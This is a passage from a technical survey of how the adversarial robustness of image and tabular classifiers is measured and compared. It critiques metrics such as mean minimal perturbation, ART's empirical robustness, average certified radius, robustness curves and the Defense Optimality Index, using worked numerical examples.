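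If no perturbation changes the prediction on one input, the mean is infinite, so the search needs a cap, and the choice of cap can decide which classifier ranks higher. If the search stops at 1 instead of 5, A's fifth input counts as 1 and A's mean falls to 0.28, below B's 0.6. A has the higher mean only when the cap is above 2.6.

A mean distance of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the classes are. Fawzi and colleagues compare the mean distance with a baseline, κ, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest input of the opposite class. They call a classifier non-robust when its mean distance is far below κ. For their 5 × 5 line images, κ is about 2.83. The linear classifier that adds up the pixels has a mean distance of 0.05, which is less than 2% of κ.

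If a classifier gets every input right, its mean distance can't exceed the baseline κ, because moving an input onto its nearest neighbour from the other class changes the prediction. But with more data, that neighbour tends to be closer, so κ tends to shrink even if the classifier stays the same.

The mean should also be reported with accuracy, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite mean. For Fawzi and colleagues, a larger mean suggests that a classifier has learned a stronger concept only if its error rate is comparable to that of the classifier it is compared with.

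A second average measures robustness to random noise. For each input, it uses the largest radius at which random points on the surrounding sphere change the prediction no more often than a chosen rate, such as 1%. At that rate, the radius for a linear classifier on 784 pixels is about 12 times the distance to the decision boundary.

### Dividing by the size of the input

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a relative version of the mean to compare DeepFool with other attacks:

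ρ̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Here r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for x, n is the number of test inputs, and both norms are ℓ2. Dividing by ‖x‖ makes the result the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

But the division also gives more weight to inputs with small norms, and this can reverse a ranking. Take a dim image with a norm of 1 and a bright one with a norm of 10:

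| Classifier | Distance, dim image | Distance, bright image | Mean distance | Mean relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.125 |

E has the larger mean distance, and F has the larger mean relative distance. Both comparisons are valid, but using relative distance assumes that a given change matters more on a dim image than on a bright one.

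The norm of an input also depends on where zero is. Many programs subtract the average image before classifying, which shifts every input but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Computing ‖x‖ after that step changes the index even though the classifier is the same. The effect is worse in standardised tables, where zero means an average value. A person who is average on every feature then has a norm of 0 and an infinite relative distance, and the large relative distances of people who are nearly average dominate the mean.

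Like Fawzi and colleagues' version, the DeepFool index does not depend on whether the original prediction was right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report each network's test error beside its score, and the less accurate network sometimes has the higher score. On CIFAR-10, LeNet misclassified 22.6% of the test images and Network in Network 11.5%, but LeNet scored higher. On ImageNet, CaffeNet also had a higher error and a higher score than GoogLeNet. On MNIST, the more accurate network scored higher.

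### The median

The median is the distance at which the prediction has changed for half of the inputs. One very robust input can't move it much, and it can be computed without a value for inputs whose prediction never changes, as long as more than half do change. Classifier A's median is 0.1 whether the search stops at a distance of 1 or 5.

The median depends very little on the most fragile inputs. A classifier with distances of 0.001, 0.001, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has the same median as B, although nearly invisible changes flip two of its five predictions. A low percentile, such as the distance at which 5% of predictions have flipped, is a better measure of the worst cases.

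### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), split the question in two. For a chosen budget ε, adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a distance of at most ε, and adversarial severity is the mean distance of those inputs alone:

frequency = P[d(x; f) ≤ ε]

severity = E[d(x; f) given that d(x; f) ≤ ε]

With the wrong-answer distance, frequency is one minus robust accuracy. Low frequency and high severity are both good, since high severity means that the inputs that flip need larger changes.

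The choice of budget matters as much here as the cap does for the mean. At ε = 0.5, A has a frequency of 80% and B has 0%. At ε = 1, A's frequency is still 80% but B's is 100%, so A now looks better. Severity at ε = 1 is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so A's four fragile inputs flip under much smaller perturbations, on average, than B's inputs do.

Severity can be misleading on its own, because making a classifier more robust can lower it. Suppose a classifier has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. At a budget of 0.5, its severity is 0.28. If better training raises the last three distances to 0.6, those inputs leave the average and severity drops to 0.1, although no input has become more fragile. Frequency falls from 100% to 40%, reflecting the improvement. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency generally more important and use severity to separate classifiers with similar frequencies.

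### Averaging over successes only

A widely available metric has the same weakness as severity and lacks the frequency that would correct it. IBM researchers built the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), one of the attack libraries in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define its "empirical robustness" as

ER = (1/|I|) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖, summed over the inputs i in I

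I is the set of inputs whose prediction the attack changed, |I| is the number of inputs in that set, and δᵢ is the perturbation the attack found for input i. Nicolae and colleagues describe this metric as equivalent to the average minimal perturbation in the DeepFool paper. That is true only if the attack changes the prediction for every input, because the DeepFool index averages over the whole test set. In effect, the toolbox's metric is severity with perturbation size measured relative to ‖x‖ and ε set to the largest size the attack can reach.

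Apart from the division by ‖x‖, this is the average that ranks D (0.3) as more robust than C (0.2). It also breaks the rule that a better search can only lower an estimate. Suppose a stronger attack flips one more of C's inputs, at a distance of 0.9. C's average over successes rises from 0.2 to 0.43, so C now looks more robust than D because the attack improved. The average over successes is therefore not an upper bound on the mean true distance, nor is it a lower bound.

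Counting each failure as a distance equal to the cap avoids this. The resulting mean is an upper bound on the mean of the true distances, each cut off at the cap, and a stronger attack can only lower it. In the same example, C's capped mean falls from 3.08 to 2.26.

When no attack succeeds, the formula divides by zero. The documentation for *art.metrics* in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gives no value for this case. Holistic AI, a company that makes software for auditing AI systems, recommends the same metric for comparing models and defences, and its source code returns 0.0 when no prediction flips. Zero is the worst possible score, so a classifier that withstands every attack ranks below one whose predictions flip under very small perturbations.

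The usage example in that code also hides a failure. It scales two inputs up by 10%. One prediction flips and the other doesn't, but the function returns 0.1, the same value it would return if both had flipped.

The choice of attack affects the metric in other ways. The toolbox function measures perturbation sizes in the norm of the attack the user names, or in ℓ2 if that attack has no norm, so runs with different attacks can give figures in different norms. A fixed-budget attack may also use its whole budget even where a tenth of it would change the prediction. If it perturbs every image by 0.03, the metric mostly reflects the tester's choice of 0.03.

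Reporting the number of failures would solve much of the problem. The small attack toolkit in *Robustness metrics* averages ℓ0 and ℓ2 distances over successes only, but it also counts successes and failures. HEART (2024), an extension of ART, reports clean and robust accuracy together with the mean perturbation size over all attacked inputs, including those where the attack failed. This mean is hard to interpret because the size of a failed perturbation isn't the distance needed to change the prediction. An attack that stops at a budget of 0.03 contributes 0.03 for an input whose true distance may be 0.3, and one that returns the original image after failing contributes 0.

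ART also offers an average that needs no attack. Its loss sensitivity is the mean ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient at the test inputs, and lower values are meant to indicate a smoother model. Nicolae and colleagues present it as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but it samples the gradient only at the inputs, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point. Scaling up a network's logits, which can defeat attacks that use cross-entropy, can also lower the loss sensitivity, even though the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction stays the same.

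### Inputs the classifier already gets wrong

Real classifiers make mistakes, unlike the four made-up ones, so an index needs a rule for the inputs they get wrong. Suppose B gets one of its five inputs wrong, still with a distance of 0.6 to the nearest change of prediction. Classifier G gets all five right and has a distance of 0.5 on each.

| Rule for the wrong input | B | G |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its distance | 0.6 | 0.5 |
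| Leave it out | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Count it as 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Count its distance as negative | 0.36 | 0.5 |

Counting the distance for misclassified inputs rewards a classifier for wrong predictions that are hard to change. Leaving those inputs out means that two classifiers are averaged over different inputs. A classifier that gets only the easiest 60% right is averaged over those, while a more accurate one is also averaged over harder inputs, which usually lie closer to the boundary. HEART lets users choose between two kinds of accuracy that differ in whether they count inputs misclassified before the attack. If a classifier gets half of all inputs right and half of those survive the attack, its "robust" accuracy is 25% and its "adversarial" accuracy, which covers only the inputs it got right at first, is 50%.

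The average wrong-answer distance counts each misclassified input as zero. It combines accuracy and robustness in one number, which is convenient for ranking classifiers, but a low value could come from many mistakes or from correctly classified inputs that lie close to the decision boundary.

Giving misclassified inputs negative values instead of zero distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. DEEL, a research project, offers both options in its library for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Its index averages the Lipschitz lower bound on the distance. For a misclassified input, this is a lower bound on how far the input has to move before the answer becomes right, so the true penalty could be larger. An average that mixes positive and negative values is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true average.

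### Units in tabular data

Unlike pixels, the columns of a table don't all have the same unit. Suppose one loan classifier looks only at income and another only at years in the current job. For a rejected applicant, the first classifier's prediction would change after a $5,000 rise in income and the second's after one more year in the job. Because dollars and years can't be compared directly, these distances don't show which classifier is more robust.

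| Unit for income | Unit for time in job | Distance, income classifier | Distance, job classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 year | 5 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 1 year | 0.5 | 1 |
| $20,000 (standard deviation, bank 1) | 8 years (standard deviation, bank 1) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $50,000 (standard deviation, bank 2) | 5 years (standard deviation, bank 2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Changing the unit of income reverses the order of the two classifiers. Standardising, which divides each feature by its standard deviation, removes the arbitrary choice of unit but makes the distance depend on the people in the data, so the classifiers rank differently for the same applicant at the two banks. No choice of unit is neutral, so reports of distances for tabular data should state the scaling used.

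CERScore, from *CERTIFAI* by Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), is designed for such data. It is the mean distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual, an altered version of the input that the classifier puts in a different class. A genetic algorithm searches for the counterfactual. It starts with random candidates that have a different prediction, keeps the closest ones, mutates and combines them, and repeats. The search needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on tree ensembles. Because the search may miss the nearest counterfactual, the computed score can only overstate the true mean distance.

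CERScore counts mismatches for categorical features such as occupation. For numerical features, it divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between a value and the feature's median. One extreme income barely affects this measure but can inflate a standard deviation. If more than half of the people have the same value, such as zero boat insurance policies, the median absolute deviation is zero and the programmer has to choose another divisor.

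Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, redefine the size of a perturbation as its squared ℓ2 norm plus a penalty on pairs of changed features. The penalty is small when the two features are strongly correlated and larger when they are unrelated. The authors standardise all features and leave categorical ones to future work.

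The choice of penalty strongly affects which alteration counts as small. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, a search that minimised only the ℓ2 size altered 28.2 features on average, while a search with the correlation penalty altered 7.5, for alterations of typical ℓ2 size. The penalty applies only to pairs of features, so it adds nothing when just one feature changes, however unusual the change.

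### Which class an input can reach

All the indices so far treat every flip alike, although mistaking one class for another may be harmless or serious. Kuriabov and colleagues replace the single number with a table, the tolerance-region confusion matrix. An ordinary confusion matrix counts the inputs of class i that a classifier puts in class j. Theirs counts the inputs of class i that the classifier puts in class j after some alteration of size at most τ. They measure size by the combined penalty, though any norm would work.

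In a toy example with four classes in a plane, where the ℓ2 norm measures perturbation size, the classifier makes no mistakes on the original points. Perturbations of size at most 0.30 can change the prediction to class 1 for 74% of the points in class 0, to class 2 for 14%, and to class 3 for none. A mean distance for class 0 would not show these differences between target classes.

Two numbers then summarise the matrix. With N inputs, K classes and Cᵢⱼ as the count in row i and column j:

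γa = (1/N) · Σ Cᵢᵢ

γv = (1/KN) · Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed over i ≠ j

γa is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right either unaltered or after some alteration within τ. It is therefore never below clean accuracy, and it rises with τ. Kuriabov and colleagues describe γa as robust accuracy, but robust accuracy falls as τ grows.

The other summary, γv, does measure vulnerability. Its maximum is (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 with ten classes. The researchers computed it for four classifiers on 100 MNIST digits:

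| Classifier | γv at τ = 120 | γv at τ = 350 | γv at τ = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Single decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
| Convolutional network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 |

They conclude that the random forest is the most robust and the network the least, although the network has the highest accuracy on the original digits. At τ = 700 the network is at the maximum, so the search could turn nearly every digit into every other class.

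The comparison is unfair to the network, however, because only its search used the classifier's own gradients. For the other three classifiers, the researchers trained smooth stand-in networks to copy their outputs, searched on the stand-ins, and then checked each altered digit on the original classifier. When an alteration fooled the stand-in but not the original, they counted the class as out of reach. Pintor and colleagues found the same failure in attacks on the wrong model, and it may make the three classifiers look more robust than they are. Kantchelian and colleagues, who computed exact distances for tree ensembles on a digit task, found random forests very easy to fool. The forest's 0.006 may therefore be mainly the result of a poor stand-in.

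HEART also measures robustness for each class as the share of successful attacks whose perturbation exceeded a given size. It leaves out failed attacks, so if attacks succeed on only 3 of 100 inputs in a class, the result for that class is based on those 3.

### The average certified radius

Researchers who work on randomized smoothing usually compare smoothed classifiers by the average certified radius, which averages lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction. It is the mean of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) over the test set, where σ is the noise level and p is the share of noisy copies of an input that get the top class. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong count as zero.

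Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using this metric. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" gets the largest possible certified radius on every cat, about 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies per input. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its average is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

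They also show that the average is extremely sensitive to inputs that are already easy. The reason lies in the shape of Φ⁻¹, which gets very steep as p approaches 1:

| Change in p | Change in radius |
|---|---|
| From below 0.5 (wrong) to 0.55 (right) | 0 to 0.13σ |
| From 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.25σ to 0.52σ |
| From 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.33σ to 3.09σ |

Correctly classifying nearly all of the last 1% of an easy input's noisy copies counts about six times as much as correcting a mistake. The result also depends on how many noisy copies are drawn. Drawing a million instead of 100,000 raises the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to about 4.3σ, which benefits only the easiest inputs.

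Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods had raised the average while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard inputs. They then deliberately discarded hard training samples and concentrated on easy ones, and reached the best average of any method on CIFAR-10. This is stronger evidence than the "cat" classifier, which nobody would use, because it shows that optimising the average leads to classifiers that are less robust on part of the data.

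Ranking methods by the average is a problem even when papers also report certified accuracy at several radii, as they usually do. Those figures would make the "cat" classifier's weakness obvious, since it scores only 10%, but competition on the average still led to the training methods that Sun and colleagues criticise. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how p is distributed over the test inputs, so that readers can see whether an improvement came from the easy inputs or the hard ones.

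## Choosing between classifiers

A higher index shows that classifier B is more robust than classifier A only if both indices come from the same test inputs, the same norm and an equally thorough search for the smallest perturbations. The search must also overstate both classifiers' robustness by about the same factor, and the gap between the indices must be too large to come from chance in the choice of test inputs. Greater robustness then justifies choosing B only if the index gives weight to the perturbation sizes that matter in use and B is still accurate enough on ordinary inputs.

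### Same inputs, same effort

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks using a common set of 1,000 images, leaving out the images each network got wrong. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%, so the networks' averages were taken over quite different sets of images. They repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly and got consistent results. This second comparison is fair but covers only images that are easy to classify.

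An attack with the same settings isn't equally difficult on every network. In one attack, the wrong class has to win by a chosen logit gap. With a gap of 40, this attack almost never succeeded on one small MobileNet, although that network was among the most vulnerable when measured by the smallest perturbations. The range of the logits differs between networks, so a gap of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others.

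A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to search for the smallest perturbation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured the robustness of a large collection of image classifiers with its usual attacks and again with AutoAttack. The average score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 under AutoAttack, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Nearly all the classifiers' scores fell sharply, but the adversarially trained ones kept scores of about 0.6 to 0.7. When two classifiers' scores come from different papers, the difference between them may therefore reflect the attacks rather than the classifiers.

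### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget:

ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with dᵢ > ε) / n

Here n is the number of test inputs and dᵢ is the wrong-answer distance of input i, which is zero if the classifier already misclassifies the input. The curve starts at clean accuracy and drops each time the budget reaches another input's distance. A curve drawn from estimated distances lies on or above the true curve.

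Suppose four inputs have distances 0, 1, 2 and 5. The curve stays at 75% up to a budget of 1, at 50% up to 2 and at 25% up to 5. The area under it is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2, and the mean distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2. The two are always equal because each of the n inputs adds 1/n to the height of the curve from zero up to its own distance dᵢ. It therefore contributes an area of dᵢ/n, and these areas add up to the mean.

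If one classifier's robust accuracy curve lies above another's at every budget, the mean and median distances also favour that classifier. If the curves cross, the mean distance favours the classifier with the larger area under its curve, but the median or the robust accuracy at a particular budget may favour the other.

### An early demonstration

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how much the choice of budget can matter. They compared five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. One had ordinary training, and each of the others used one of four methods: adversarial training; KW, which trains with a robust loss; MMR + AT, which combines adversarial training with a penalty for small margins; and MMR-UNIV, a variant that enlarges margins in two norms at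 once. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified under ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Training | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR + AT | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, where MMR-UNIV is only one point better. Relative to KW, it goes from 5 points ahead to 19 points behind. All three budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. The errors come from PGD with a library's default settings, so the true errors may be higher.

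Risse and colleagues also proved that the ranking of two classifiers by robustness can reverse at any choice of budgets. Given a finite set of budgets and any other set that doesn't overlap with it, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers, both with perfect clean accuracy, such that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. In the proof, some inputs lie near the first classifier's boundary and far from the second's, and the rest lie the other way round. Each group of inputs then affects only one classifier's errors at these budgets, so the distances to that classifier's boundary can be chosen to make the two error rates cross as often as needed.

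Risse and colleagues criticised the common practice of reporting robustness at a single perturbation budget. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 did so. A single budget also gives researchers a target to train towards. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the robustness curves of networks trained for a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundary just beyond the budget used in the test, which readers can't see from a single result at that budget.

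A perturbation budget that is sensible for comparing classifiers on one dataset may be unreasonable on another, because the distance between classes varies. With brightness from 0 to 1, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images from different classes is 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches half this distance, not the full distance, as the paper that reports these distances concludes. If two images of different classes are 0.27 apart, a perturbation of 0.135 turns either one into the image midway between them, and the classifier can give that image only one label. The conflict affects only the closest pairs at first. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, barely above the 8/255 budget that is standard for CIFAR-10.

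### Rankings at one budget

RobustBench still ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one perturbation budget per dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. *RobustBench* (2020) explains that its tables also list each model's clean accuracy and architecture, and whether its training used extra data. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests automated robustness tools, used the top ten models from a March 2026 snapshot, all evaluated at 8/255 under ℓ∞.

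Using a fixed budget and a fixed attack makes thousands of separate evaluations comparable. But AutoAttack returns no distances, so plotting a curve of accuracy against budget requires running it again at each budget.

Scionis and colleagues examined what this practice misses, using 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They estimated distances on 1,000 images per dataset under all four norms, with the pool of minimum-norm attacks described earlier. Running the whole pool takes many queries, so they looked for mixes of attacks that need fewer. A program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the attack optimality score per extra query. This score compares an attack's curve with that of the whole pool.

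The program stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each mix extends the previous one. Scionis and colleagues built the mixes on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The average scores of the two groups differed by at most 0.4 points, so the mixes don't seem to be tuned to particular defences.

The table compares the 12,000-query mixes with AutoAttack on those 13 networks. It omits the ℓ0 norm because AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version. A stronger search gives a lower robust accuracy.

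| Norm | Networks where the mix does at least as well over the whole curve | Networks where it does at least as well at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the new mixes, because its score measures closeness to a pool that contains the mixes' own attacks but not AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to draw AutoAttack's curve as straight lines between ten budgets. Straight lines lie above a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, which makes AutoAttack look weaker. At the standard budget, where neither problem arises, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger under ℓ∞, the norm that most robustness papers use.

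The ℓ2 results show that a good standard attack can overstate the robustness of some classifiers more than others. At the ImageNet budget of 3.0, the mix reduced the robust accuracy of network I3 from the 20.3% measured by AutoAttack to 15.5%, and that of network I2 from 27.5% to 25.6%. Relative to the mix's figures, AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy by about 31% for I3 and 7% for I2.

Stopping an attack too early can also reverse a ranking. Under ℓ0, with 4,000 queries per image, CIFAR-10 network C15 ranked just above C8. With 8,000 queries, C15 ranked clearly below C8 because its distances had shrunk much more. 4,000 queries were closer to enough for C8 than for C15.

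### Rank changes across budgets and norms

Scionis and colleagues then ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places over the range. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These counts exaggerate the problem a little, because the ranking at very small budgets is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, and at very large budgets most networks have near zero robust accuracy, so a few images can move a network several places.

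Some reversals are large, however. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, network C19 has a robust accuracy of 70.3% and C9 has 58.9%, but C9 has the larger mean distance. Their robust accuracy curves cross at a larger budget.

Changing the norm has an even greater effect. The next table lists five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with each network's rank by mean distance and the norm it was trained to resist.

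| Network | Trained for | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each network trained for one norm ranks first under that norm. C6, the most robust under ℓ∞, is in the bottom half under the other three. Even C9, which was trained for three norms at once, ranks only 15th under ℓ∞. On ImageNet the order depends less on the norm, and the same three networks are near the top under all four. A claim that one classifier is more robust than another therefore has to include the norm, and someone who doesn't know which norm fits their application should compare classifiers under several.

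### The Defense Optimality Index

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI. For every test image, they take the largest estimated distance that any network in the comparison achieves. The curve for these best distances is the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary network as robust on each image as the best real one. The index of a network f is then

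DOI(f) = (area under f's curve) / (area under the frontier)

Both areas cover budgets from zero to the one at which the frontier reaches zero. No network's distance exceeds the frontier's on any image, so this range covers every network's entire curve. By the area identity, the numerator is f's mean distance, counting misclassified inputs as zero, and the denominator is the mean of the best distances. The denominator is the same for every network, so the DOI ranks networks in the same order as their mean distances.

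In the previous section, classifier A has distances of 0.1 on four inputs and 4.6 on the fifth, and classifier B has 0.6 on all five. The best distances are 0.6 on the first four inputs and 4.6 on the fifth, with a mean of 1.4. A's DOI is 1.0/1.4 = 71% and B's is 0.6/1.4 = 43%. A scores higher, although a much smaller perturbation flips its prediction on four of the five inputs. The DOI is as sensitive to a few very robust inputs as the mean distance is, because it divides each classifier's mean distance by the same number.

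By the identity, adding a network to the comparison also can't change the order of the others, because it changes only the denominator of their scores. If a third classifier has a distance of 2 on every input, the mean of the best distances rises to 2.52, and A and B drop to 40% and 24%, but A's score is still 5/3 of B's. Only the values of the scores depend on which networks are compared, which Scionis and colleagues list as a limitation and address by publishing a fixed set.

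DOI percentages are harder to interpret than mean distances. A stronger search can only lower a mean distance, but it can raise a classifier's DOI if it lowers the frontier more than it lowers the classifier's own distances. Under ℓ0, C9's DOI rose from 60.8% to 64.6% between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, although none of its distances can have grown. Publishing the mean distance beside the DOI would avoid this confusion.

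Scionis and colleagues present the DOI as a ranking that needs no reference budget. It does not require choosing one, but it counts every budget up to the largest distance equally, which is also a choice. C6 has the highest ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10, 87.7% against 83.8% for C4. At 8/255, however, C6 ranks third, with a robust accuracy of 66.7% against 67.9% for C4. A user who expects perturbations of about 8/255 has no reason to prefer C6 for its lead at other sizes.

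Six of the eight rankings, one for each pair of norm and dataset, were also identical at all three query levels. This shows that the search had mostly converged, but not that the distances are correct, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients.

### The Robustness Index

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, propose an index for detectors of phishing websites and network intrusions:

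RI = (1/ε_max) · (area under the accuracy curve from 0 to ε_max)

By the same area identity, stopping the area at ε_max caps every distance there, so the index is the mean of min(dᵢ, ε_max), divided by ε_max. For the four inputs with distances 0, 1, 2 and 5 and a maximum of 4, it is (0 + 1 + 2 + 4)/16 = 0.44. This is the capped mean with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so it depends on the cap in the same way.

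Since no correct curve rises above clean accuracy, the index can't exceed it either. Two of their published values do. After adversarial training, the intrusion detector has a clean accuracy of 0.73, but its index is 0.78 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.92 under PGD. Either value would require the detector to be more accurate under attack than on clean inputs.

A second problem affects all the PGD results. Rajhans and Khawarey ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01, so it could change no feature by more than 0.1, but they plotted accuracy up to a budget of 0.3. Raising the budget beyond 0.1 therefore lowered accuracy under PGD by almost nothing. On the phishing data, the one-step fast gradient sign method cut accuracy to 0.30 at the largest budget, while PGD left it near 0.72. When a one-step attack beats a many-step one, it is a well-known warning sign that the many-step search failed.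 They attribute the difference to feature scaling and PGD's projection step, but the 0.1 limit is a simpler explanation. The lower index, from the one-step attack, is the better estimate, though it is probably still too high.

### Choosing which sizes count

Robust accuracy at one budget, the Robustness Index and the DOI are all weighted areas under the same curve. Let w(ε) be the weight given to budget ε, and let W(d) be the total weight of all budgets below d. Then

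weighted area = mean of W(dᵢ)

| Weight on budgets | Resulting index |
|---|---|
| All on one budget | Robust accuracy at that budget |
| Equal up to ε_max, none beyond | Robustness Index |
| Equal everywhere | Mean distance, and the DOI's ranking |

Writing the weights down forces the user to state how much an increase in distance matters. Suppose perturbations below 2/255 are harmless in some application and anything above 8/255 would be obvious to a human reviewer. Then equal weight between 2/255 and 8/255 and none elsewhere is a reasonable choice. Increasing an image's distance from 10/255 to 40/255 would not change that index, but it would raise the mean distance. It is best to fix the weights before seeing any results, since someone could otherwise choose them to favour a preferred classifier.

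### Rejecting a candidate early

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries. Suppose a user has a classifier A, evaluated with 12,000 queries per image, and is considering B. The user first attacks B with 4,000 queries per image. If B's curve is already below A's at every perturbation budget, the user can reject B and save the remaining 8,000 queries per image, because more queries can only lower B's curve.

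The rule holds if a stronger search would not lower A's curve, but that curve is also only an upper bound. Suppose the searches give mean distances of 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, while the true means are 0.8 and 0.95. The rule then rejects B, although B is more robust. Ruling this out would require a certified lower bound for A that exceeds B's estimate.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the measured distances. In the example, A is C6 and B is C9, and C6's mean ℓ∞ distance is nearly twice C9's. The rejection would be wrong only if the factor by which the search overstated C6's distance were nearly twice the factor for C9. That is unlikely, since AutoAttack and the new mixes give results for C6 within 0.2 points of each other at 8/255.

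The risk is greatest when the reference classifier, A, masks its gradients, because its inflated curve would then lead the user to reject candidates that don't mask theirs. The reference should therefore get the most thorough attack, including black-box attacks, before anyone compares a candidate with it. The rule can only reject candidates, so one whose curve is above the reference's after 4,000 queries still needs the full search.

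### The price in clean accuracy

Even a classifier that is truly more robust may be the wrong choice if it makes many more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Su and colleagues found that, across 18 ImageNet networks, the average smallest perturbation shrank in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate as that rate fell. Halving the error from 40% to 20% would therefore reduce this distance by as much as halving it again to 10%. They also found that the architecture family mattered more for robustness than the size of the network.

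Those networks came from accuracy competitions and were all fragile by today's standards. The pattern therefore describes differences between small distances, and we can infer little from it about how much accuracy a defended network loses.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the clean accuracy lost by 186 defended models on RobustBench. It compared each model with the published accuracy of an undefended network of the same architecture, or of a similar one where Bunzel found no exact match. The gaps are averages in percentage points.

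| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to undefended network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Only two defended models did better than their undefended match, each by 0.4 points. Defending a model may lower its performance by more than these gaps, because some defended models had extra training data. Bunzel also reports much larger gaps between the defended models and the best undefended model of any kind, but those are partly due to the undefended model's better architecture.

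It is less clear whether greater robustness must reduce accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations from earlier work. The first is that accuracy and robustness provably conflict for some kinds of data. The second is that networks rely on features that predict the class well but that small perturbations can easily alter. The paper also notes that additional unlabelled data has improved the trade-off.

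*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied the weight that training gives to clean images, in two CIFAR-10 networks. These are the accuracies at the lowest weight and the next one up:

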